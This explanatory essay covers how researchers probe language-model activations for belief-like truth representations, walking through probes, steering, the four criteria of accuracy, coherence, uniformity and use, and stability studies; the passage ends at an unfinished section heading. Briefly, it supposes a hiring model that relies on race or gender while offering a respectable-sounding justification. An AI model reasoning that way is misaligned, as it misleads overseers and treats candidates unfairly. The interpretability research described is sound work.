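# Measuring belief in language models: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use as tests of a belief representation

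## Looking for beliefs inside a language model

A large language model is a program that takes in text and assigns probabilities to what might come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. They answer many factual questions correctly and some falsely. When an answer is false, the model may represent the falsehood as true, or it may represent the truth and write something else. Since about 2022, researchers have tried to tell these cases apart by examining the numbers a model computes while answering. If some pattern in those numbers marks statements as true or false, and the model uses those marks when it produces text, then the pattern plays much of the role that beliefs play in people.

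Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, give a practical reason for measuring beliefs inside a language model. Suppose a firm has a model interview job candidates and recommend whom to hire. The model could rely on a candidate's race or gender and still produce a respectable justification that doesn't reveal this. The two philosophers propose four criteria for calling an internal state belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. The experiments that bear on these criteria use a few techniques.

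### From text to a probability distribution

Current language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of a common tokenizer that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces each piece with a numerical identifier. The model then replaces each identifier with a vector, a list of numbers with thousands of entries in real models. At this point a token's vector depends only on that token.

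The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a small neural network transforms each token's vector separately. A token's vector at a given layer is called an activation, and it depends on context. Keller and Eisenmann explain that the vector for "bat" may start out with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose the animal features in later layers if "baseball" came earlier in the text.

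Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. In "New Orleans is in", the activation for "New" cannot depend on "Orleans", while the activation for "in" can draw on the whole phrase. Researchers looking for a model's belief about a complete sentence therefore usually read the activation at its last word or at the full stop.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's activation by a matrix to get one number for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities by raising e to the power of each number and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. After "New Orleans is in", a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a very low one. To write a passage, the surrounding software picks a fairly probable token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

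Developers train such a model in two phases. In pre-training, they feed it the beginnings of existing passages and adjust its parameters to raise the probability it gives to the token that came next. In fine-tuning, they make it more useful in conversation, typically by having people rate its answers and adjusting the parameters to favour the kind that raters prefer.

### Probes and how to score them

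A probe is a small separate model that researchers train to read some property from activations. To build a probe for truth, they run a list of true and false statements through the language model, save an activation for each statement, and label each activation as true or false to match its statement. The probe never receives the statement. Herrmann and Levinstein compare the procedure to using only a brain scan to infer whether a person considering a claim believes it.

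The simplest version is the linear probe. It has a weight for each entry of the activation, plus one constant. To score an activation x, it multiplies each entry by its weight, adds up the products, adds the constant b, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

score = σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Suppose activations have only two entries, the weights are (2, −1) and the constant is −0.5. The activation (1.5, 0.5) gives a total of 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2 and a score of about 0.88. The activation (−0.5, 1) gives a total of −2.5 and a score of about 0.08. Training adjusts the weights and the constant until true statements score high and false ones low. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and a statement scores higher the further its activation lies along it. If true and false statements separate along such a direction, researchers call it a truth direction.

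The probe was trained to make its score match the labels, so a score of 0.88 does not necessarily mean that the language model is 88% confident.

There are two common ways to grade a probe on statements it was not trained on. One is the percentage of statements it labels correctly, counting a score above 0.5 as "true" and a score below it as "false". The other is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the probe gives a random true statement a higher score than a random false one. Four sentences with invented scores show the difference.

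| Statement | Truth value | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | true | 0.9 |
| Seven is larger than two. | true | 0.4 |
| Penguins can fly. | false | 0.6 |
| Toronto is in Japan. | false | 0.2 |

Two true and two false statements make four true-false pairs. The Paris sentence scores higher than both falsehoods, and the sentence about seven scores higher than the Toronto sentence but lower than the one about penguins. The true statement scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. The percentage correct is only 50, because the true sentence about seven scores below 0.5 and the false one about penguins scores above it.

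Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC and the percentage correct can differ widely when a probe is applied to a new subject. If the true statements there score 0.95 and 0.9 and the false ones score 0.8 and 0.7, the AUROC is 1 but the percentage correct can still be 50, because the direction separates the statements but the cut-off is in the wrong place. An AUROC of 0 means that every false statement scores higher than every true one, so the activations separate the two classes but the probe's sign is reversed.

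### Steering and ablation

A successful probe shows that a model's activations carry information about truth, but not that the model uses that information. A study by Li and colleagues (2023), the main example in Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), illustrates the problem. Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves in the board game Othello, with no description of the board or the rules. They then trained probes to identify, from the activations alone, whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, and the probes had an error rate of only 1.7%. But the activations may have merely recorded the list of moves, and the probes may have computed the state of the board from that list.

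To test whether a model uses the information a probe finds, researchers change the activation and see how the output changes. Steering adds a vector to the activation x, which becomes x + αd for a direction d and a chosen strength α, and the model continues its computation from the new activation. Ablation removes part of the activation. In the crudest form, researchers switch off whole neurons. To ablate a single direction d of length 1, they subtract the part of the activation that lies along it, so that x becomes x − (x·d)d. The Othello model did use the information the probes had found. When researchers edited its representation of the board, its predicted moves changed to fit the edited board, even when no legal game could have reached that board.

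The corresponding test for truth is to push a statement's activation towards falsity. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that must choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple for a walk in the rain. If researchers push its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and the model switches from the umbrella to the newspaper, that is evidence that its choice depended on the representation. A large enough push in any direction will disrupt a model's output, so the useful comparison is with a push of equal size in a random direction.

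### Asking, betting and paying for forecasts

Asking a model what it believes gives some evidence, but the evidence is weak. Fine-tuning rewards answers that raters like, which may not match what the model represents as true. The software also chooses tokens partly at random, so the same question can get inconsistent answers on different runs, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) emphasize in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. Small changes of wording can change an answer too. Goldstein and Levinstein regard this instability as potentially the most serious threat to ascribing beliefs and desires to language models, but they also consider the possibility that a model has a stable view behind its shifting answers and that some of those answers are lies.

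People also flatter and lie, but decision theorists have ways to measure their credences despite this. A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. One method is to offer someone a choice between a bet that pays a dollar if P is true and a bet that pays a dollar if Q is true. Someone who takes the bet on P presumably thinks P is more likely. Another method is to pay people for forecasts using a strictly proper scoring rule, under which they can expect to earn the most only by reporting their actual credences.

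The Brier score is the standard example. In the version that Herrmann and Levinstein give, a person who announces credence x in a claim receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the claim is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false. Suppose the person's real credence is p. The payment they should expect is

p[1 − (1 − x)²] + (1 − p)(1 − x²) = 1 − p + p² − (x − p)²

Only the last term depends on x, and it is zero exactly when x = p. Someone whose credence is 0.7 can expect to be paid 79 cents on average for honestly reporting 0.7, but only 70 cents for reporting 1.

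A prompt can offer a language model the payment, but the model can't receive the money, and it's unclear whether it would care about money if it could. Pre-training does supply a kind of scoring rule. The usual penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the next token, which is also strictly proper. But this rule scores forecasts about text. A high probability for "Louisiana" is a forecast of how the passage continues, and where people commonly write something false, a more accurate forecast gives the falsehood a higher probability.

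Researchers might instead infer a model's beliefs from behaviour richer than answers to questions. In 2024, Herrmann and Levinstein thought models showed too little of this behaviour, since they "simply output probability distributions over tokens" and did no long-term planning. That judgement is now dated. By 2026, Goldstein and Levinstein could point to coding agents that break a task into parts, run tests and revise their plans when something fails, and *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) argues for ascribing beliefs to highly capable models on behavioural evidence alone. There is still a case for looking inside, because researchers can read every activation exactly, edit any of them, and return the model to the same starting state before each trial. They can do none of this with a human brain.

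### Three views of what a belief is

Whether internal evidence is the right kind depends on what one takes belief to be, and three views recur in the literature.

- On the inner-representation view, which philosophers call representationalism, to believe something is to have an internal state that represents it and plays the right causal role in the system. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes an estimate from 2011 that most contemporary philosophers of mind hold some form of it.
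- Dispositionalism identifies believing something with being disposed to act and react in certain ways, whatever the inner mechanism.
- Interpretationism says that a system has the beliefs that best predict its behaviour on the assumption that it is rational. Some versions set the bar so low that, as *AI Wellbeing* notes, a thermometer might pass.

Probing suits the first view best. Herrmann and Levinstein grant that many accounts of belief don't require an internal representation of truth. They look for one because of the evidence available in the case of language models, and they don't claim that every believer must have one.

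### The argument from next-token prediction

Some philosophers and linguists think it is a mistake to look for beliefs in a language model, because a system built to predict tokens is the wrong kind of thing to have them. The best-known statement of this view is Shanahan's *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022). Given the prompt "The first person to walk on the Moon was", a model continues with "Neil Armstrong". Given "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to", it continues with "the Shire". The first answer is about the real world and the second is about a novel, but Shanahan holds that the model does the same thing in both cases, which is to generate the words that are statistically likely to follow.

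Shanahan then distinguishes knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. A model can assign a high probability to "little" after "Twinkle, twinkle", even though there is no fact "that twinkle twinkle little" to know. He also considers and rejects the suggestion that training might nonetheless produce internal mechanisms that deserve to be called beliefs. He argues that the bare model has no access to any reality against which to measure its words, so its mechanisms cannot in themselves be sensitive to whether those words are true.

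Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this argument infers how a system reaches its goal from what the goal is. A model can track truth as a means to its training objective even if truth is not the objective. Evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, yet they track the truth in some domains some of the time. Similarly, a single record of Burundi's location could help a model predict how an atlas entry, a customs form or a weather bulletin continues. Keller and Eisenmann likewise call it a misconception that a simple training objective implies simple internal processing. In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024), Downes, Forber and Grzankowski argue that saying a model is "just" predicting tokens is no more justified than saying it is just doing linear algebra. The reasons for describing a model in terms beyond linear algebra are also reasons for describing it in terms beyond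 token prediction.

Shanahan's distinction between the two kinds of knowledge seems right, and the nursery rhyme shows that some predictions don't require facts. But neither point establishes his claim that no internal mechanism could be sensitive to truth.

In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan rejects the reading of his position on which a chatbot is merely a token predictor and therefore cannot have beliefs. He is concerned with when the word "belief" is appropriate, and he ties it to behaviour. We ordinarily use the word for creatures that can be told to go and see whether a pot is full, look, and change what they say. On his account, it fits a bare model poorly and a chatbot somewhat better, and less caution is needed as systems gain cameras, tools or bodies. Finding a truth direction in the activations wouldn't refute any of this.

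Hattiangadi and Schoubye recently made an argument that does concern the internals. They mainly argue against the idea that a model's outputs mean anything, but they also contend that any implicit beliefs a model has are about statistical correlations between tokens. Part of their case is that "bat" receives the same vector whether it refers to the mammal or the sports equipment. That is true of the vector a token starts with, but not of the activations in later layers, which change with the surrounding text. This correction doesn't affect their further point that any set of vectors can be interpreted in many ways, so a difference between two activations doesn't by itself establish what either is about.

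The Othello model is some evidence that the possibility in the reply is real. It was trained only to predict the next move, yet it came to represent a board it had never been given. It probably did not rely on memorised games, because it played just as well from an opening that the experimenters had left out of its training data. But the case is narrow. Goldstein and Levinstein concede that the rules of Othello resemble a grammar more than they resemble the physical world, and that later work found the model relying partly on a patchwork of heuristics. A record of where the pieces are is also still some way from a general mark that sorts statements into true and false. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open that language models have no such mark, in which case they think describing the models as having beliefs would probably not be very useful.

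## The four criteria as Herrmann and Levinstein set them out

If a model does have a general mark for truth, researchers need a way to recognise it. Herrmann and Levinstein circulated their criteria in 2024, and the journal *Minds and Machines* published them in 2025. The criteria apply to an internal state together with a decoder, such as a probe, that reads it. They are meant to pick out states that both do for the model roughly what beliefs do for a believer and can be measured and interpreted by people.

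### Accuracy

A representation meets the accuracy criterion if the decoder's outputs are accurate on questions the model should be able to answer. True-or-false verdicts should mostly be right, and credences should do well under a strictly proper scoring rule such as the Brier score. Herrmann and Levinstein also suggest including claims that no one could know, such as that the Milky Way has an even number of stars, to check that the credences are suitably uncertain.

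Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy because true beliefs would help explain why language models perform so well. If a model's supposed beliefs were mostly false and this made no difference to its performance, something else would explain its success, and calling those states beliefs would add nothing to the explanation.

The requirement resembles the principle of charity, which philosophers developed for interpreting people. Donald Davidson's interpreter has to work out what a speaker of an unknown language means and believes at the same time. She can't begin unless she assumes that the speaker is mostly right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining, but she need not assume this about harder questions, such as monetary policy. David Lewis posed a more general problem. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) restates it as the problem of solving for the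 beliefs, desires and meanings of a man called Karl, given the facts about him as a physical system. A researcher with access to every activation in a model is in a similar position. Lewis's version of charity credits Karl with the errors we would have made given his evidence and training, as well as with true beliefs.

Herrmann and Levinstein grant that requiring a model's beliefs to be reasonable rather than true might be more appealing philosophically, because a developer controls the model's evidence and could, like Descartes's demon, feed it falsehoods that would then be reasonable for it to believe. They choose truth for practical reasons. It is hard to know which falsehoods a model ought to believe after training on most of the high-quality internet, but easy to check whether Paris is in France. True beliefs also explain success better than merely reasonable ones. Herrmann and Levinstein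 allow that reasonableness might be the better test for models trained on specially curated or synthetic text.

Accuracy can only be tested on settled questions. Researchers can't grade a probe on whether Keynesian economics is broadly correct or whether humans have free will, although they would most like to know a model's view on questions like these. On a list of settled facts, the true statements are also the ones that are easy to verify online and that the scientific community accepts, so a probe that detects one of these properties can score as well as one that detects truth. In one early case, a probe that had done well on its own test set failed when researchers added negated sentences.

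### Coherence

Coherence requires that the decoded beliefs be consistent and that the decoder work on logical combinations of sentences. Herrmann and Levinstein call the second requirement richness. For true-or-false verdicts, consistency means logical consistency or something close to it. For credences, it means obeying the probability axioms. For example, the credences in a statement and its negation should add up to 1, and the credence in "A and B" should never exceed the credence in A.

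Sentences that express the same state of affairs should also get the same result. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" are not related by "and", "or" or "not", but they describe the same arrangement, so a decoder that gives them different results is responding to the wording.

There are several reasons to require coherence. Decision theorists and formal epistemologists usually define credences over a whole system of propositions and hold that rational credences obey the probability axioms. Davidson went further and argued that isolated states that fail to cohere with one another would not be beliefs at all. Coherence also matters for measurement. If a probe indicates that a model strongly believes that Paris is in France, researchers want to infer that the model disbelieves the negation. If the decoded beliefs changed with every rewording, there would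 be no good answer to the question of what the model really believes.

A test of coherence doesn't require knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd or even, but the credences in the two possibilities should still add up to 1. The criterion's weakness is that many properties other than belief are also coherent. The statements true in some other possible world, for example, are consistent with each other. "Believed by most Westerners" is nearly coherent, although most could believe A and most believe B while only a minority believe both. A probe trained only for consistency, such as contrast-consistent search, may therefore find one of these other properties.

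### Uniformity

Coherence concerns logical relations between sentences, while uniformity requires that one decoding scheme work across subjects, such as the locations of cities, the sizes of numbers and the qualities of job candidates. If the same direction separates true from false sentences in two domains but points towards the true ones in one domain and the false ones in the other, Herrmann and Levinstein count that as two schemes.

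Uniformity matters mainly because researchers want to decode beliefs where they don't already know the answers. They can train a probe on statements about cities and numbers, but they can trust its output on statements about a job candidate only if the model uses the same representation there. A model might instead track truth with a different mechanism for each subject. Herrmann and Levinstein say it would then have beliefs in some sense, but no single belief-like representation.

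Herrmann and Levinstein describe uniformity as a pragmatic requirement and admit that it departs from accounts of belief that don't require internal representations. Whether a representation is uniform depends partly on the available methods. Suppose the truth of simple sentences is easiest to read at an early layer and that of complex sentences at a later one. A probe fixed to one layer would detect little uniformity, but a method that could predict the right layer for each sentence might detect a great deal in the same model. In 2024 the evidence from simple probes was mildly unfavourable to uniformity, because Marks and Tegmark had found different truth directions for affirmative and negated statements about cities.

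### Use

A representation meets the use criterion if the model tends to use it to determine its output, in a way appropriate for a belief. Both everyday psychology and decision theory treat beliefs as guides to action. Without this criterion, information found by a probe could count as a belief even if the model never uses it.

Herrmann and Levinstein pair the umbrella case, in which the altered model chooses a newspaper for the rain, with a second imagined case. A shopper who wants to save money can buy one record player for $50 or a similar one for $75. The model recommends the first because it is cheaper. Researchers then shift the model's activation for "75 is bigger than 50" towards falsity, and it recommends the second, again "because it is cheaper". This result would be more telling than the umbrella one, because the goal of saving money stays the same and both the new recommendation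 and the reason for it fit the altered belief. A shift that merely damaged the model would be unlikely to produce a mistake so consistent with that belief.

Herrmann and Levinstein admit that use is hard to test because no one knows the overall procedure by which a model turns beliefs into text. The effect of editing a grammatical representation is easy to predict. If researchers change the representation of "people" from plural to singular, the model should favour "is" over "are". The effect of editing a belief is harder to predict because beliefs affect output only in combination with other things. For example, true beliefs help a model whether it is trying to inform someone or deceive them, but it will write different sentences in each case. Researchers can measure how much a model's performance on a particular task drops after an intervention, but in 2024 there was no comprehensive test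 of use across tasks.

### Six statements in a plane

An invented example shows how the criteria can give different results for the same direction. Suppose activations have only two entries, so each statement is a point in a plane. After studying statements about cities, a researcher proposes d = (1, 0) as the truth direction. A statement's position along d is its first coordinate, and the probe applies the function σ to that number.

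| Statement | Truth value | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | true | (2, 1) | 0.88 |
| Paris is not in France. | false | (−1, 2) | 0.27 |
| Toronto is in Japan. | false | (−2, 0) | 0.12 |
| Seven is larger than two. | true | (1.5, −1) | 0.82 |
| Two is smaller than seven. | true | (−0.5, −1) | 0.38 |
| Seven is not larger than two. | false | (−1, −3) | 0.27 |

**Accuracy.** With a cut-off of 0.5, the probe labels five of the six statements correctly, or 83%. If we treat its scores as credences, they earn an average of 90 cents under the Brier payment rule. Announcing 0.5 every time would earn 75 cents.

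**Coherence.** The scores for the first Paris sentence and its negation add up to 1.15, and those for "Seven is larger than two" and its negation add up to 1.09. Both sums should be 1. The error is larger for rewording, where "Seven is larger than two" scores 0.82 and "Two is smaller than seven" scores 0.38, although they state the same fact. The average error on the three tests is 0.23. Testing richness would need another sentence, such as "Paris is in France and seven is larger than two". Its score should be between 0.88 + 0.82 − 1 = 0.70 and 0.82, the lower of the scores for its two parts.

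**Uniformity.** The probe labels all three city statements correctly but only two of the three number statements. The line from the average false point to the average true point also differs between subjects, running along (1, 0) for cities and (0.6, 0.8) for numbers. The cosine of the angle between these directions is 0.6, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. If the researcher had started with the numbers and put the cut-off halfway between their average true and false points, the resulting probe would label every number statement correctly but would label all three city statements as true.

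**Use.** The points alone are not enough to test this criterion. Suppose the researcher asks which country Paris is in and pushes the activation for "Paris is in France" three units to the left. The probability of the answer "France" falls from 0.95 to 0.35. An equal push upwards, which leaves the probe's score unchanged, lowers that probability only to 0.90. When the question is whether seven or two is larger, the leftward push lowers the probability of "seven" from 0.90 to 0.50, and the upward push lowers it to 0.85. If we subtract the effect of the upward push, the direction accounts for a drop of 0.55 for the city question and 0.35 for the number question.

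### Degrees without thresholds

It isn't obvious whether this direction is belief-like. Herrmann and Levinstein hold that all four criteria come in degrees, and that the more fully a representation meets them, the more helpful it is to think of it as belief-like. They set no threshold for any criterion and give no weights for combining them. By these criteria, then, one representation is clearly more belief-like than another only if it does at least as well on all four and better on at least one. If another direction handled rewording perfectly but had half the effect on the model's answers, the criteria would not determine which of the two was more belief-like.

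Because the standard sets no thresholds, a defender could describe any failure as a lower degree of success, which might seem to make the standard unfalsifiable. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that people's beliefs aren't perfectly coherent either, but are coherent enough for theories of belief to be useful. This is a good reason not to demand perfection. But the comparison with people is limited, because whether language models have beliefs at all is part of the dispute. We already have overwhelming reason to ascribe beliefs to people, so finding another inconsistency in theirs doesn't threaten the practice.

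An all-or-nothing standard of coherence would be too strict. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, trained probes on 12 open-weight models to estimate the probabilities that a statement is true, false or neither. They took pairs of statements, P and x, together with the conditional "Given x, P", and checked whether a single joint distribution could produce all the estimates. At most 0.21% of the pairs passed exactly, but the estimates were usually close to a set that would pass. The typical adjustment to each probability was 1.5 percentage points for statements about cities, 5.2 for medical statements and 6.2 for word definitions. A yes-or-no test would have counted nearly all of these pairs as failures and would not have shown the difference between the subjects.

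The criteria can also give unfavourable results. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) applies them to representations of emotion in language models. The evidence for use is strongest, coherence has partial support, and uniformity is not yet established. Accuracy has no direct analogue, because no fact makes an emotion representation correct or incorrect. So a state can influence a model's output without qualifying as a belief. This is a fairly easy case, though, since few people would have mistaken these representations for beliefs.

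Uniformity leaves more room for evasion, because if a simple probe fails on a new subject, a defender can always say that a better method would succeed. That reply deserves weight only once someone produces the method and tests it on subjects not used to design it. A researcher can avoid the problem by choosing the decoder, the test statements and the pass marks in advance. The claim that a particular direction meets those marks on the criteria could then be refuted, though the general claim that models have belief-like representations to some degree is much harder to refute.

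Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, object that the standard may be too permissive. They borrow a distinction between believing a claim and accepting it, which means treating it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. A defence lawyer, for example, may accept a client's innocence for the length of a trial. Accepted claims guide behaviour, occur in many domains and have to be fairly consistent, so they could meet much of the standard. Unlike beliefs, which respond to evidence, they vary with practical stakes. Friedman and Duede think current probes are too coarse to detect this difference and that researchers need to observe behaviour across many situations.

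The objection shows that a high score across subjects is not enough. Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity criterion covers subject domains, whereas varying the stakes would test uniformity across contexts. But researchers can read activations while they vary the stakes, so the objection is a reason to combine probing with behavioural tests.

### Harding's three conditions

The criteria partly resemble an earlier proposal about representation in general. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, wanted to make sense of explanations such as this one: a model wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. Harding sets out three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent a property:

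- **Information:** the pattern carries information about the property.
- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** an activation could, at least in principle, represent the property wrongly.

Harding measures information as the reduction in uncertainty about a property Z that comes from knowing the activation h:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

H(Z) is the uncertainty before one sees the activation, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's average logarithmic penalty can't be lower than the remaining uncertainty, so a successful probe puts a lower bound on how much information the activations carry about truth. Suppose the six statements in the plane are the only ones that matter. Half of them are true, so H(Z) is one bit. The probe's average penalty is 0.49 bits, so the activations carry at least 0.51 bits about truth.

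To test use, Harding proposes an intervention that removes this information and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged as far as possible. If the model uses the information, its performance should get worse. No one knows how the later layers decode the information, so Harding requires the intervention to make every plausible and successful probe less certain. Removing one direction may not be enough. In the plane, ablating the horizontal direction moves the number statements to (0, −1), (0, −1) and (0, −3). The vertical coordinate still separates the two true statements from the false one, so the model's performance might not change.

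Herrmann and Levinstein match Harding's information criterion with their accuracy criterion, and Harding's use criterion with their own. They consider a separate misrepresentation condition redundant, because a model with a representation of truth can always give a claim the wrong truth value. Coherence and uniformity have no counterpart in Harding's account, since a representation of grammatical number, for example, doesn't have to respect logic.

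Information and accuracy are less closely linked than Herrmann and Levinstein suggest. If a decoder called every true statement false and every false statement true, its output would carry complete information about truth but be entirely inaccurate. A researcher could reverse the labels, but would need a reason to think that the reversed labels match how the model treats the statements. Tests of use can supply that reason. If pushing an activation in a certain direction makes the model act as though a statement were false, then that direction represents falsity for the model.

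Another question is why information and misrepresentation should be separate conditions. Goldstein and Levinstein explain that on Fred Dretske's account, a state can carry the information that something is so only if it is so, which rules out error. But Harding's statistical notion allows for mistakes, because an activation can usually occur with a property and occasionally without it.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, rejects the misrepresentation condition on other grounds. Harding includes it because correct representation should explain success and misrepresentation should explain failure. Yetman replies that this depends on how a system uses the representation. Someone who holds an accurate map of Toronto upside down will reliably get lost, while a map that is right only about the highways works well for a driver who never leaves them. The second map is also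 a possible counterexample to the accuracy criterion, since it is mostly wrong yet explains a success. Herrmann and Levinstein can reply that accuracy applies only where we expect true beliefs, but someone still has to identify those cases.

Yetman regards Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria as conditions on one kind of representation, and suggests making their use criterion more precise by requiring that the state play a causal role in the mechanism that produces the behaviour and support behaviour that persists through small changes in circumstances. Harding's conditions apply relative to a single task, but Yetman thinks a representation should help explain behaviour across a range of tasks, much as a map helps with any route through the city. That seems right for belief too. A model that relied on "75 is bigger than 50" only when shopping for record players would meet the use criterion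 to a low degree.

### Stability over time

All of this concerns what a model believes at one moment. People's beliefs are also fairly stable from day to day and change in a mostly sensible way when they learn something. On the standard Bayesian view, someone who learns E should move from credences P₀ to P₁ = P₀(· | E), so that the new credence in each claim is the old credence conditional on E.

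Herrmann and Levinstein left stability out of their criteria because philosophers agree less about constraints on belief over time than about constraints at a single time, and because in 2024 no one had made a sophisticated attempt to use probes to compare a model's beliefs at different times. They also distinguished changes during training from changes within a conversation. It's unclear how stable beliefs should be during training. Within a conversation, they thought it might be reasonable to require that a model generally keep certain beliefs when it gets new information.

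*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted by 54.7% after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and queries about safety. Grok 4's stated political beliefs shifted by 27.2% after it read texts from the opposing side. These shifts don't show that either model had an unstable internal representation of truth, because they were measured in stated beliefs, and moral and political arguments may be good reasons to change one's mind.

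Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), a group at Google DeepMind that includes Shanahan, studied models' internal representations in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They took yes-or-no questions, supplied both possible answers, and trained probes to tell the factual answer from the other. Their main tests used Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. When they first told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it some reversed answers, the probe ranked false answers to basic science questions above true ones. The probe's direction might only have tracked which answer the situation called for, so they added opposite-day examples to the training data and fitted a new direction that stayed correct under that prompt.

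They then replayed longer conversations, including one in which the model gradually began to describe itself as a god. The new direction still ranked answers to general factual questions correctly, but on questions about the conversation's topic it came to rank the false answers above the true ones. This change was much weaker when the same kind of material appeared as an explicitly labelled science-fiction story.

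The opposite-day result can't be due to learning, because the instruction gives no evidence about whether sound travels through a vacuum. The longer conversations are harder to interpret, because the model's beliefs may have changed or the direction may represent what is true for the character it is playing. Some of the questions, such as whether the model has conscious experiences, also have no settled answer, so they can't be used to test accuracy.

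Dies and colleagues developed a measure that could serve as a fifth criterion. It draws on Hannes Leitgeb's theory that a stable belief remains probable on the supposition of anything the believer doesn't reject. Suppose a model gives equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also considers "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible. Its belief about Oslo is more fragile. The stability of a belief P is the share of the other statements x, among those the model doesn't disbelieve, that leave P above a threshold t:

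γ(P) = (number of x for which Pr(P | x) > t) / (number of x)

If P's probability stays above the threshold under seven of ten suppositions, its stability is 0.7. The threshold is the lowest probability of truth among the statements that the probe classifies as beliefs. For the median model, average stability was 0.88 for cities, 0.74 for word definitions and 0.71 for medical statements. A statement's own probability accounted for less than half of the variation in stability.

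Their main estimate of Pr(P | x) differs from an ordinary conditional probability in that doubt about x can lower it even when x has nothing to do with P. This happens because they treat "Given x, P" as neither true nor false if x is false. A second estimator, which corrects for this, ranked beliefs in a broadly similar order but put most of them close to 1, so the ordering is more informative than the absolute values.

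Dies and colleagues tested whether stability predicts behaviour by pairing beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stability, then challenging the model three times about each one. In each of the three subjects, support for the answer changed more on the less stable beliefs in 10 of the 12 models. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference was entirely above zero in only 11 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, and entirely below zero in one.

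This measure concerns suppositions at a single time, so it doesn't specify how beliefs should change over a conversation. A higher score also isn't always better. A model that held on to a falsehood against all evidence would score very well on stability but, as Dies and colleagues point out, would not be reliable. Under a criterion for change over time, a model would have to score higher for giving up a belief when it receives good evidence and lower for giving one up because a user keeps disagreeing.

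## Accuracy alone: a truth probe that failed on negated sentences

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) judged an early truth probe by accuracy alone, which left much about the probe unresolved despite its good score. Their paper, *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, starts from the idea that a language model needs some internal record of whether a sentence is true in order to predict what follows. For example, a text that says "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to go on to call this an old misconception, while one that says "The Earth orbits the sun" is more likely to move on to other planets.

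A model could have an internal record of what is true and still write falsehoods, because it produces one token at a time and can't revise earlier ones. People used to call Pluto the smallest planet, so "smallest" is a plausible word after "Pluto is the". Once the model has written it, there are few ways to finish the sentence truthfully. Azaria and Mitchell hoped that a probe could flag the finished sentence as false.

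### Six topics and a small neural network

They assembled 6,084 statements, about half of them true: 1,458 about cities, 1,200 about companies, 1,008 about animals, 930 about chemical elements, 876 about inventions and 612 general scientific facts. They built all but the scientific facts from tables. For example, they used the row for hydrogen to write "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", then swapped in the number from another row to make the false statement "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They used ChatGPT to generate the scientific facts and their opposites, which two people checked.

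Azaria and Mitchell ran the statements through two open models, OPT-6.7b and Llama 2 7B, and saved activations from five of each model's 32 layers. Their probe was a neural network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. Unlike a linear probe, this network can respond to combinations of features.

For each topic, they trained the probe on the other five and tested it on the one they had left out. Facts learned about cities are no help with chemical elements, so a good score would suggest that the probe had found something common to all the topics. These are the percentages correct at each model's best layer:

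| Topic left out of training | OPT-6.7b | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81 | 92 |
| Companies | 81 | 87 |
| Inventions | 73 | 89 |
| Scientific facts | 68 | 83 |
| Elements | 62 | 69 |
| Animals | 61 | 78 |
| Average | 71 | 83 |

Asking OPT directly whether a statement was true gave much less accurate results. Even with three or five labelled examples in the prompt, OPT got only about 54% right.

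The probe's scores also reflected more than the probability OPT assigned to a sentence. OPT gave "The Earth is flat" a probability almost 18,000 times that of "The world is round and rotates", but the probe scored the first sentence at 0.03 and the second at 0.62.

On 245 sentences generated by OPT, the probe for the best layer classified 64% correctly with the usual cut-off of 0.5. Its AUROC was 0.76, and the accuracy was low partly because the probe labelled too many sentences true. Azaria and Mitchell used 30% of the sentences to choose a new cut-off of 0.88, and the probe then classified 71% of the rest correctly.

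### Adding "not"

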